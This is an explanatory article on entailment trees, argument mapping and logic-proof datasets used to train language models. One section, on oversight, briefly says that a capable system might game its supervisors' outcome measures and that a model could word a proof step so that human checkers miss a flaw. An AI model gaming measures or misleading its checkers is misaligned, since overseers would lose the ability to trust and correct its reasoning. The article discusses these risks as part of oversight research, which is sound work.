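# Entailment trees and step-by-step natural-language proofs outside mathematics

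## What is an entailment tree?

An entailment tree is an argument in ordinary sentences, arranged so that each conclusion follows from the statements directly beneath it. The claim being argued for is at the top, and the statements the argument takes for granted are at the bottom, where a reader can check them one at a time. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) built the first dataset of such trees, 1,840 of them for school science questions, and trained language models to write more. Question-answering systems of the time could show a sentence or two of evidence for an answer but rarely how the answer followed from it, so it was hard to find the mistake behind a wrong answer. The format also appeals to people who want to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

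The steps of an entailment tree are written in English, so someone has to read each one and judge whether it follows. The tree is therefore not a formal proof of the kind a proof assistant can check against fixed rules.

### A worked example

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, show a model answering a multiple-choice question about a busy airport. Which measure would be most effective in reducing air traffic congestion: giving pilots feedback on their performance, giving passengers flight information, adding aircraft, or adding runways? The model receives three facts and picks runways. With the wording slightly tidied, its argument looks like this as a tree:

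```
H.  Adding runways would be the most effective of the four
    measures for reducing congestion at the airport.
    :
    :  (no step given)
    :
I2. As an airport gains runways, traffic congestion in
    that area usually decreases.
    |
    +-- I1. An airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
    |       |
    |       +-- P1. A runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
    |       +-- P2. Airports have runways for airplanes.
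    |
    +-- P3. As an area gains pathways, traffic congestion
            there usually decreases.
```

H is the *hypothesis*, which combines the question and its proposed answer into one statement. P1, P2 and P3 are *leaf premises*, which are taken as given. I1 and I2 are *intermediate conclusions*, sentences the model derived along the way. A *step* is one inference from a set of premises to one conclusion. This tree has two steps. P1 and P2 give I1, then I1 and P3 give I2. Creswell and Shanahan's system works upwards from the facts, which is *forward chaining*. A system could also start from H and look for premises that would support it, which is *backward chaining*. Each set of premises it proposes as jointly sufficient is a *decomposition*.

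Most readers will nod the argument through, but it has several soft places.

The step to I1 is valid but doesn't need P2, because if runways are pathways for airplanes, then so are airport runways. The step to I2 is less certain because of the word "usually". New pathways might relieve congestion in most cases even if new runways, which are one kind of pathway, do not. "Traffic" may also change meaning within the tree, since P3 seems to be about roads and the question is about aircraft.

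The largest gap lies between I2 and H. Even if adding runways usually reduces congestion, it may not be the *most effective* of the four measures. The tree contains no premise about pilots or passengers. A pupil sitting an exam can fairly reason that one option must be right and that only one fits the facts supplied, but an airport planner could not. To close the gap, the tree would need a further premise, something like "none of the other three measures would reduce congestion as much", which readers could then dispute.

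### Two senses of "follows"

Whether the step to I2 is a good one depends on the standard, and there are two in use.

In the strict sense, premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes such premises as "necessarily sufficient" and contrasts them with premises that only make a conclusion likely. If every swan observed so far has been white and Smoothy is a swan, then Smoothy is probably white but may be black. Inferences like this are *defeasible*, meaning that they are reasonable on the current evidence but may have to be withdrawn when there is more. The strict sense also requires words to keep the same meaning from premise to conclusion, which is the worry about "traffic".

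Many logicians also require a conclusion to follow from the form of the sentences alone, whatever the sentences are about. "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, so Peter is Greg's cousin" never leads from truth to falsehood, but only because of what "cousin" means. Arguments in ordinary language rely on word meanings so often that a purely formal test would reject nearly all of them. The workable strict standard for entailment trees is that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true.

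The ordinary sense of "entailment" comes from research on whether computers can recognise what a text implies. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined it in the opening paper of the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the record of a contest run by the PASCAL research network. They wrote that a text entails a hypothesis if people could infer the hypothesis from the text as they would typically interpret it. This included very probable inferences. For example, one text in their data described a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that the cardinal died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as an entailment, although in theory the cardinal could have been badly wounded and died the next year. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, about a later round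 of the contest, used the wording that became standard: a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, found a problem with that wording. Anyone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle will infer that he most likely lost, even though the text leaves open who won. They instead ask whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, rather than only that it is probable. They also make entailment relative to a group of readers. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" for people who know where Paris is. A chemist can infer from "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, but most other people cannot. So whether a step follows, in the ordinary sense, may depend on the reader, which is awkward if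 the person checking the tree lacks knowledge that the model used to write it.

Dalvi and colleagues chose the ordinary sense and trained their annotators to write steps that "a person would typically infer". The step to I2 probably meets that standard, but it fails the strict one.

The choice between strict and ordinary entailment matters more as a tree gets taller. Strict entailment carries through any number of steps: if the leaves are true and every step holds, the root is true. With ordinary entailment, every step can hold without the leaves entailing the root. Korman and colleagues give the example of a long mathematical proof in which each line is obvious from the one before, although no normal reader could leap from the axioms to the theorem. Much of a tree's appeal is that it can bring a reader to a conclusion they could not reach in one step. But if the steps only usually hold,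 a reader who accepts all of them has no guarantee that the root is true.

### Valid, sound and connected

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. Dalvi and colleagues call a tree valid if the children of each non-leaf sentence entail that sentence, and sound if it is valid and its leaf premises are true.

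Creswell and Shanahan give a more exact version, which treats the argument as a sequence of steps. The sequence becomes a tree if you leave out any step that nothing later uses and write a sentence twice when two steps need it. Their four definitions, numbered here from 1, are:

- A *reasoning step* is a pair $\langle s, i \rangle$, where the selection $s$ is a set of statements and the inference $i$ is a single statement.
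- A *reasoning trace* is a pair $\langle C, \mathcal{T} \rangle$, where the context $C$ is a set of statements and $\mathcal{T} = \langle s_1, i_1 \rangle, \dots, \langle s_n, i_n \rangle$ is a sequence of steps.
- A trace is *connected* if, for every step $k$ and every statement $q \in s_k$, either $q \in C$ or $q = i_j$ for some $j < k$.
- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and, in every step, $i_k$ logically follows from $s_k$.

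A trace is connected if each premise is either part of the context or the result of an earlier step. In the airport case, $C = \{P1, P2, P3\}$. The first step has $s_1 = \{P1, P2\}$ and $i_1 = I1$; the second has $s_2 = \{I1, P3\}$ and $i_2 = I2$. This trace is connected because P1, P2 and P3 belong to the context and the model derived I1 in the first step.

A short program can confirm this by comparing strings, and the test catches real errors. Creswell and Shanahan trained one comparison model to write a proof followed by an answer. When the context also included irrelevant facts, that model used made-up facts in 60% of problems. Their own system, which selects premises by sentence number, did so in at most 1%.

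The other half of validity is whether $i_k$ follows from $s_k$. This is a judgement about meaning, so comparing strings cannot settle it, and Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that they cannot guarantee it for every step. Their definition uses the strict sense, "logically follows", but their airport example contains a step that follows only in the ordinary sense. Under their definition, the airport trace is therefore connected but not valid.

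### Why an overseer would want one

When a model answers a question that its user could not have answered, the user lacks the knowledge to judge the answer as a whole. An entailment tree replaces that one large judgement with many small ones. The airport example requires six: whether each of the three premises is true, whether each of the two steps follows, and whether I2 settles the question.

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, made an early case for this kind of supervision. It distinguished between judging a system by its results and judging it by whether its reasoning has the right structure. For a forecast decades ahead or a choice of policy, results arrive too late or not at all, and a capable system might learn to game whatever measure of results its supervisors use. Judging the reasoning avoids both problems, but somebody must be able to split the long task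 into short ones that each make sense alone, and a single entailment step is about as short as such a task can get.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, reach a similar arrangement from theoretical computer science, where a powerful prover makes a claim and a limited verifier tests it with small checks. Their example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has clashes. The organiser can easily compare two entries but may lack the time or knowledge to check a long argument in one pass. The mathematical method works because each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. If the schedule must meet $J$ requirements and the organiser tests one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least $1/J$. For a step written in plain English, the chance of catching a flaw is unknown. People may miss the flaw every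 time they check, and a model may have worded the step to make them miss it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that splitting a judgement into parts helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They think it is unclear how far this holds for difficult research questions. Experts will still disagree about some parts. In an entailment tree, for example, nine leaves might be trivial while the tenth contains the entire dispute. Doubts about different parts may also be correlated, which makes it hard to combine the verdicts.

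In research on these checks, *natural-language inference* (NLI) is the task of labelling whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. A *verifier* is a model or person that judges whether a step follows or a premise is true, and a *weak judge* is a verifier less capable than the model that wrote the argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weak judge can score a stronger model's answers. *Prove What You Can* (2026) prompts a model for a compact proof tree in natural language and a label of "True", "False" or "Uncertain", which correspond to the NLI labels of entailment, contradiction and neutral.

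### How a tree can fail

There are four separate ways for a tree to go wrong, and a check for one of them may miss the others.

1. A leaf premise is false. Perfect reasoning is no protection, as the golden toasters show. In the airport tree the premise to worry about is P3, and somebody would have to look outside the tree to find out whether it is true.

2. A step does not follow. Creswell and Shanahan print a specimen from their own system, on an artificial logic puzzle. One rule is that anyone red and kind is smart. The model noted that Gary is kind, noted again that Gary is kind, and concluded that Gary is smart, without ever showing that Gary is red. Every premise came from the context, so the trace is connected. The answer was even correct, because other rules in the puzzle do make Gary red. A right answer is therefore poor evidence of a valid tree, and a broken tree does not show that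 its conclusion is false.

3. The conclusion does not answer the question. In Creswell and Shanahan's system a separate model decides when to stop and then picks the option that "most closely matches" the last inference. Matching is not inferring, and this is how "congestion usually decreases" became "most effective". Dalvi and colleagues require the root to be the hypothesis itself, which turns the gap into a missing or faulty step that a verifier can at least see.

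4. The tree has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. If the model composed it to support an answer reached in some other way, it is a *post-hoc rationalisation*. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user can do without faithfulness when the only aim is to decide whether to accept a claim, since a sound argument supports its conclusion whoever wrote it and why. It becomes essential when the user wants to learn something about the model, such as whether it will reason the same way about the next airport.

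## What did argument mapping teach before language models?

Lawyers, philosophers and teachers diagrammed arguments long before language models, mostly so that other people could find the weak points. They ran into many of the difficulties that entailment trees now raise.

In 1913, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting trial evidence. The lawyer wrote each piece of evidence and each inference as a numbered sentence, then drew a chart with a symbol for each sentence and lines from the evidence to whatever it tended to prove. Testimony and circumstantial evidence had different symbols, and further marks recorded whether the lawyer believed each item. Wigmore claimed only that a chart could show what someone believed and how they had reached that belief, not what they ought to believe.

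Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher, thought that logicians lumped together premises that have different roles. *The Uses of Argument* (1958) splits an argument into six parts. For example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the *data*), so presumably (the *qualifier*) Harry is a British subject (the *claim*). This step relies on the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects (the *warrant*), which rests on the nationality laws (the *backing*). The claim may fail if, for instance, both of Harry's parents were foreigners (the *rebuttal*).

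In Toulmin's layout, the claim of the airport argument is only that runways would help, because none of the three facts supplied is a comparison of the four measures.

```
DATA                           QUALIFIER        CLAIM
The plan adds runways,   --->  presumably, ---> adding runways will
which are pathways for         |                reduce congestion at
airplanes.                     |                this airport.
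       |                       |
     since                   unless
       |                       |
WARRANT                        REBUTTAL
As an area gains pathways,     the delays come from a shortage of gates or
traffic congestion there       controllers, or the new runways attract
usually decreases.             enough extra flights to fill them.
       |
  on account of
       |
BACKING
(nothing supplied)
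```

An airport planner might raise these rebuttals. The entailment tree has no place for them, so someone can check it without thinking about gates or controllers. You could add "the delays do not come from a shortage of gates" as another premise, but the list of possible exceptions is open-ended.

The tree also treats P1 and P3 alike, as leaf premises. Toulmin's layout separates them, and its empty backing box makes it obvious that nobody has given evidence for P3. The layout also has a separate box for the qualifier. In the tree, "usually" is just a word inside a sentence, and it was dropped in deriving H.

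Later teachers of informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, mostly preferred simpler maps, with boxes for claims and arrows for support or objection. These maps were tedious to revise by hand and caught on only when software could redraw them. An entailment tree resembles one of these maps without the objections.

### Premises that need each other

Two premises are *linked* if they support a conclusion only together, and *convergent* if each supports it separately. *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004) describes confusing the two as students' most common mistake. For example, "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" are linked premises for "Socrates is mortal". A student who draws them as separate reasons wrongly implies that each supports the conclusion without the other.

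The children of a sentence in an entailment tree are meant to be linked, so if somebody refutes P3, the tree gives no support to its conclusion. Suppose the planner also had records from another airport, where delays fell after a new runway opened. Those records would be a convergent reason, and the case for runways could still hold without P3. But this second reason would need its own tree with the same root, and a verifier who saw only the first tree would underrate the case.

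Most everyday arguments leave some premises unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write out the premises of 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and other models. On average, about 41% of an argument's premises were implicit. The share was 52% in a 2010 debating handbook and 38% in ordinary model-written arguments, so models seem to spell out more of their assumptions than people do.

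The Melbourne course that Twardy taught used a mechanical check for missing premises, the "Rabbit Rule", devised by Neil Thomason: "You can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits." Every meaningful term in a conclusion must appear somewhere in each reason for it. In the airport tree, "most effective" breaks the rule because it appears in H and nowhere beneath it. Although Twardy thought any twelve-year-old could apply the rule, bright university students kept breaking it in their own maps for the first half of the semester. They were probably filling in the missing premise in their heads without noticing, and a person checking a model's tree could easily do the same.

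The rule can miss a change in a word's meaning. Twardy's favourite counterexample is that a crust of bread is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a thick juicy steak, so a crust of bread is better than a thick juicy steak. All the words match, but "nothing" means something different in each premise. The rule would also miss the possible shift in "traffic" between roads and runways.

Supplying a missing premise also takes judgement. Twardy's students often added "People see what they expect" when they mapped a text on cognitive bias. That premise made the argument work, but it describes delusion rather than bias, and the text's author can't have meant it.

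### Relevance, acceptability and sufficiency

In 1977, the Canada-based philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed replacing the strict logical test of an argument with a looser one. A good argument has premises that are *relevant* to the conclusion, *acceptable* to the people considering it, and together *sufficient* to make the conclusion reasonable to believe. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) later based rules for scoring entailment steps on this test in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*. They use the question of whether birds can fly to show that relevance comes in degrees. The fact that the earth has oxygen is relevant, since birds breathe, but the fact that birds have wings is much more relevant.

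Johnson and Blair's test catches faults that a validity check misses. In strict logic, adding a premise never makes a valid step invalid, so the unneeded P2 in the airport tree does no harm to validity, but it fails the test's relevance requirement. The test also lets a checker identify what is wrong with a step instead of only rejecting it.

But the test is vague about how much support is enough. Blair later called sufficiency a "placeholder" for whatever standard suits the situation, so two careful people could apply the test to the same step and disagree. A premise can also be acceptable without being true. An audience may accept P3 because it sounds like common sense, although road engineers have long argued over whether new roads fill up with new traffic.

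### Carroll's regress

If a step looks doubtful, it is tempting to write down the rule it relies on and add that as a premise. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a short dialogue about what happens next. Achilles and the Tortoise consider an argument from Euclid:

- A. If two things both equal a third, they equal one another.
- B. Two sides of a certain triangle both equal a third thing.
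- Z. Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must be true if they are, and challenges Achilles to force it, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant the missing link, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write C down, and still doesn't accept Z. It now wants a further premise, D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. After D comes E. Writing $C_1$ for Carroll's C, $C_2$ for D and so on, each new premise has the form

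$$C_{n+1}: \quad (A \wedge B \wedge C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n) \rightarrow Z.$$

When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise's count stands at a thousand and one.

Abeles and Moktefi (2017), introducing a collection of essays also called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, found that after more than 120 years philosophers still had no accepted resolution of the dialogue. In one influential reading, Bertrand Russell distinguishes the statement that A and B imply Z from the act of inferring Z, so Achilles keeps offering statements while the Tortoise refuses to make the inference.

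Whichever reading is right, a person or a model still has to judge whether the conclusion of a step in ordinary English follows, even after the missing rule is added as a premise. A proof assistant escapes the regress because its rules are built into the program, which applies them without needing them as premises.

This matters for entailment trees because it is easy to make any step valid. Ryu and colleagues designed their system to add a premise of the form "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" when an argument is inductive or rests on an analogy. In the airport example, the added premise might be "if I1 and P3 are true, adding runways will reduce congestion at this airport". This makes the step valid, but anyone who doubted the step will doubt the new premise instead.

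Stating the assumption as a sentence helps somewhat, because readers can then dispute it. But it also makes a high validity score easy to get. When Ryu and colleagues only prompted models to reconstruct arguments, between 39% and 81% of the results were valid, depending on the model. Their full system, which revises its reconstructions until a logic solver accepts them, scored 100%. That score isn't evidence that the original arguments were good, because all the doubtful reasoning may have moved into the leaves.

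### Does drawing arguments improve reasoning?

Teachers of argument mapping hope it improves students' reasoning in general. Studies usually report the gain in standard deviations of the test scores. A gain of 0.7 standard deviations would lift an average student above about three-quarters of the original class.

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester courses. Van Gelder had developed the Melbourne method, so he had a stake in the results. The average gain was about 0.7, rising to 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. Other reviews had found gains of about 0.11 for a semester at university and 0.34 for college courses in critical thinking generally.

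All 26 studies tested students before and after a course, which may inflate the results. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) gives a rough idea of how much. It summarises a 2015 meta-analysis of all kinds of critical-thinking teaching, in which the average effect was 0.39 in before-and-after studies without a control group and 0.30 in true experiments. That difference is too small to account for a gain of 0.7.

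Van Gelder's enthusiasm could also explain the gains, since he had taught the Melbourne course alone. Partly to test this, Twardy, a sceptic from a neighbouring university with little teaching experience, took over a class of about 135. His students gained 0.72, compared with van Gelder's usual 0.8, but there was no control group.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared 105 Princeton students who took a 12-week argument-mapping seminar with a control group of 56 who did not. Both groups answered logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, at the start and end. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the control students by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). A marker who did not know who had written each essay also scored 15 seminar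 essays well above 44 from a lecture course. The LSAT result is more impressive because most earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, and where students had recently taken both tests, their gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large.

But Cullen and colleagues could not assign students at random, and the seminar offered much more than diagrams. Its students spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received individual feedback, while the control students had no special training in analysing arguments. Perhaps anyone who spent that long analysing arguments would improve, even without diagrams. Van Gelder's own account of the method, *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006), puts practice first and treats mapping as a way to make the practice better. Twardy suspected that the maps mattered most, because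 some traditional courses probably offered as much practice, but had not tested this.

*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011) compared mapping with hierarchical outlining in a small eight-week trial of 81 psychology students, who learned one of the two methods or were in a control group. Both trained groups beat the control group on some skills, but did not differ significantly from each other. With so few students, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for maps. Van Gelder noted in 2015 that nobody had run a large randomised trial of mapping against ordinary teaching. Mapping courses probably improve reasoning, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement comes from the diagrams.

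### Teaching models to map arguments

Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has spent several years teaching language models to analyse arguments. *DeepA2* (2021), by Betz and Kyle Richardson, used artificial arguments generated from logical formulas. Betz also worked with Ryu and colleagues to train small models to write out an argument's premises and conclusion, as van Gelder had asked students to do. They then trained the models on seven other tasks, such as judging legal arguments. These models did better on all seven than models trained only on those tasks. On the legal task, one model's score rose from 47 to 59 out of 100.

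Ryu and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the amount of training does not explain this. Models they trained on free-form analyses of arguments did worse on all seven tasks than models trained on explicit premises. This suggests that the structure itself helps, although a different model wrote the free-form analyses, so their quality may have differed too.

Mapping someone else's text is harder. The system in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) lists the claims in a passage, picks the main conclusion, and works backwards to find which claims support or attack each conclusion. Later stages separate linked from convergent premises and add unstated ones. On 42 short arguments, mostly from everyday life and philosophy, it found the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time. On longer student essays, it matched almost none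 of the links human annotators had marked, largely because the scoring required it to pick out exactly the same stretches of text. Even with the claims supplied, it scored 23 out of 100 for finding links, whereas an earlier specialised system had scored 56 without that help.

Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the maps varied considerably from one run to the next, so a reader who checks one map may have checked only one of several readings of the text. This is less of a problem with entailment trees, because the model writes the argument itself instead of interpreting someone else's.

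## What examples are models trained on?

A language model needs examples that spell out every step to learn to write entailment trees, but people rarely write that way. Researchers therefore began with artificial puzzles, which a program can generate by the hundreds of thousands along with the correct answers. Later they paid people to write trees about real subjects. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores help compare the datasets but don't show what current models can do.

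### Rule sets with computed answers

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, tested whether a language model could learn to apply rules written in English, without anyone translating them into logic. Their dataset, RuleTaker, consists of small invented worlds. This is a cut-down version of one:

```
Facts   F1. Bob is big.
        F2. Bob is round.

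Rules   R1. Big people are rough.
        R2. Anyone young and round is kind.
        R3. All rough people are green.
```

"Bob is green" is true because Bob is big, which makes him rough, which makes him green. RuleTaker counts a statement as false if it cannot be proved, so "Bob is kind" is false because nothing shows that Bob is young.

A program first makes up each world in logical notation, with up to 16 facts and 9 rules. A solver then applies the rules until nothing new follows. This determines the answer to every question, so nobody has to judge whether a conclusion follows. Finally, simple templates turn the facts, rules and questions into English.

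The *depth* of a question is the height of its shallowest proof, counted in rule applications. "Bob is round" has depth 0 because it is one of the facts, "Bob is rough" has depth 1, and "Bob is green" has depth 2.

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to answer true-or-false questions that require reasoning chains of different lengths, or depths. After training on questions up to depth 3, it answered 97.6% of depth-5 questions correctly. When trained only up to depth 2, it scored 71% at depth 3 and 37% at depth 5, which is worse than guessing. The model could therefore handle longer chains than it was trained on, but only after training on moderately long ones.

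The model did worse on two other tests. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence that a true answer depended on, the model changed its answer to false only 81% of the time, whereas a theorem prover would always do so. When crowdworkers reworded the facts and rules, the best model scored 67%, against 50% for guessing. Adding reworded examples to the training data raised this to 99%, so the first model had evidently learned the templates along with the reasoning.

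### Adding the proofs

A true-or-false answer gives a reader nothing to check. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a model to write the proof too. Here is one of its proofs, redrawn as a tree:

```
Charlie is quiet.
|   rule: anyone big and young is quiet
|
+-- Charlie is big.                (given)
+-- Charlie is young.
    |   rule: kind people are young
    |
    +-- Charlie is kind.
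        |   rule: anyone blue is kind
        |
        +-- Charlie is blue.       (given)
```

A solver can also supply these proofs and list every alternative. Some questions have more than 3,000 proofs. Tafjord and colleagues also made a version of the dataset with a third answer, "unknown", for statements that the facts neither prove nor disprove. In that version, "Bob is kind" would be unknown.

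One model wrote the whole proof at once, and another wrote it one step at a time, adding each new conclusion to the list of facts. Both trained on proofs up to depth 3. At depth 5, in the version with "unknown" as a possible answer, the all-at-once model wrote a correct proof 35% of the time and the stepwise model 86%. The all-at-once model still gave the right answer 94% of the time, so on more than half of the questions at that depth its answer was right but its proof was wrong.

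Tafjord and colleagues also trained a model to find missing premises. Given a statement that could not be proved, the model had to list every fact that would make it provable if added on its own, and it got the whole list right about 94% of the time. Twardy's students had a harder job filling gaps in real texts, because they had no small fixed vocabulary to choose from and no solver to confirm the result.

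### Reasoning without background knowledge

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a dataset called PrOntoQA to distinguish reasoning from prior knowledge. A model that correctly says a cat named Fae is not a herbivore may have reasoned from the premises, or it may already know about cats. Some of the dataset's examples have true premises, some use real words to state falsehoods such as "all mammals are cats", and some use invented words such as "wumpus". The sentences are so simple that a program can translate each step of the model's reasoning back into logic and check it.

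The best model tested was a 2022 version of InstructGPT. On five-step problems with invented words, 93% of its steps followed strictly from earlier ones. Its failures more often began with a valid step that didn't lead toward the required conclusion. For example, a model that has to show that Fae is not herbivorous might establish that Fae is a carnivore and then conclude that Fae is a mammal, which is true but doesn't help. The model did much better on problems that matched real-world facts, and it did no worse on five-step problems of this kind than on three-step ones, because it could use what it already knew to skip steps. Good reasoning about a familiar subject is therefore weak evidence that a model will reason equally well about an unfamiliar one.

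RuleTaker and PrOntoQA use only simple if-then rules. In *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023), Morishita, Morio and colleagues tested whether a broader set of rules would teach more general reasoning. First-order logic, the standard formal logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", has infinitely many valid rules of inference, but Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that they can all be derived from a small set of basic ones. Morishita and colleagues' program builds random proofs from the basic rules and fills them with random words, so a premise might read "If the hamburger runs, then Peter answers".

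The new problems were much harder. After full training, the same kind of model wrote correct proofs for 92% of RuleTaker problems but only 66% of the new ones, and 38% when proofs could reach depth 8. GPT-4, which was given only ten examples, answered about half of the questions correctly and gave a correct proof for 13%. It seldom answered "unknown", even when the facts didn't determine the answer.

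The same team's next corpus targets this kind of overconfidence. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) describes models that are given $F$ and $(F \wedge G) \rightarrow H$ and conclude $H$, although nothing establishes $G$. Creswell and Shanahan's system made this mistake about Gary, who was kind, by drawing a conclusion that also required him to be red, which it had not shown. The new corpus contains many premises that fall just short in this way, along with about 50 rules of inference and a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. Training on it raised the scores of models including Llama-3.1-70B by up to 30 points on tests of logical reasoning and up to 6 points on NLI.

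### Logic problems written by people

Randomly generated examples are very different from how people argue. For *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) spent 980 hours writing 487 sets of premises and about 1,430 conclusions in natural English. In one set, the premises are that there are six types of wild turkey, the sixth being the Ocellated, and that Tom is a wild turkey but not any of the first five types. It follows that Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey, while whether Joey is a wild turkey is unknown.

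Each sentence in FOLIO is also translated into first-order logic so that a program can confirm the labels. The writers therefore had to state common knowledge that readers would normally supply themselves, such as that if one place is inside a second and the second is inside a third, the first is inside the third.

Students who knew formal logic labelled 96% of FOLIO's test conclusions correctly. High-school and community-college students without that background labelled 62% correctly, close to GPT-4's 64%. They were judging whole arguments, and single steps would presumably be easier. But untrained readers are the people most likely to need an entailment tree, and strict logic was not easy for them even in plain English.

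Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *P-FOLIO*, added proofs to these problems. For each step, the annotator wrote a conclusion, cited the one or two premises it came from, and named the rule of inference. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, reproduce a short one about a computer monitor called LG34. Lightly reworded, it goes:

```
Premise 2.  All monitors in the lab are discounted.
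Premise 3.  Any discounted monitor has a resolution of 1080p.
Premise 5.  LG34 is in the lab.
```

D1, from 5 and 2.   LG34 is discounted.
D2, from D1 and 3.  LG34 has a resolution of 1080p.
```

This is effectively an entailment tree, although it isn't called one. Because every step cites its premises, a checker can compare each step with the premises it cites. Even careful annotators make mistakes, however, and only 202 of the 386 proofs that Ansari and Liza audited passed all their checks.

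P-FOLIO's proofs have up to 20 steps, but only 4% have more than 10. Proofs of up to five steps took the annotators about five minutes on average, and longer ones took about an hour. At that rate, a large collection of long arguments would be very expensive.

### EntailmentBank

Dalvi and colleagues built EntailmentBank from real knowledge instead of the puzzles used in earlier datasets. They picked 1,840 questions at random from 7,787 multiple-choice questions for school science exams. Most leaf premises came from WorldTree, an existing collection of scientific and everyday facts. WorldTree already recorded which facts were relevant to each question, but not how those facts combined.

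Three student annotators worked out the missing structure. For each question, software suggested relevant facts. The annotator chose some, combined them into intermediate conclusions, and continued upwards until they reached the answer. If a fact was missing, they could write it themselves. A different annotator then reviewed each step. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours. The dataset contains 5,881 steps. Trees average 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps, but half have only one or two steps, and the largest has 17.

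The guidelines asked for one inference per step and for all the knowledge that a young child would need. This is why the trees are full of statements like "a mirror is a kind of reflective object", which most adults would leave out. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps and found six common kinds of inference, here with shortened examples:

| Kind of inference | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Substitution | Reflective objects reflect light. A mirror is a reflective object. So a mirror reflects light. |
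| Applying a rule | Species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor. Horses and rhinoceroses are similar. So they may share an ancestor. |
| Adding detail or combining facts | Animals need warmth as winter comes. Thick fur keeps them warm. So thick fur keeps them warm as winter comes. |
| Inferring a class from properties | A compound is two or more elements chemically combined. Sodium chloride is two elements chemically combined. So it is a compound. |
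| Inheriting a property | An animal's shell is usually hard. Hard things can give protection. So the shell is usually hard for protection. |
| Putting events in order | Transcription takes genetic information from DNA to RNA. Translation, which comes next, takes it from RNA to proteins. So it goes from DNA to RNA to proteins. |

About a third of the steps applied a rule. Some of the examples would fail a strict test of entailment. The premises about shells show that a shell can protect an animal, but not that protection is why the shell is hard. The sodium chloride step is valid only if its first premise is a definition, since otherwise some combinations of two elements might not be compounds, even if the elements are chemically combined. A model trained on these trees learns the ordinary standard of entailment, as three annotators applied it.

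### Training a model on the trees

Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks, each starting from the hypothesis. In the easiest, the model also receives exactly the leaf premises it needs. In the second, it receives those premises mixed with 15 to 20 irrelevant facts. In the third, the model has to find its premises in the whole collection.

Their model, EntailmentWriter, writes a tree as a single line of text. The leaf premises have labels such as `sent1`, the hypothesis has the label `hypot`, `&` stands for "and", and `->` stands for "entails". Only the intermediate conclusions appear in full, because the model has to compose them. The airport tree would look like this, with line breaks added:

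```
sent1 & sent2 -> int1: An airport runway is a kind of pathway
                       for airplanes;
int1 & sent3 -> int2:  As an airport gains runways, traffic
                       congestion in that area usually decreases;
int2 -> hypot
```

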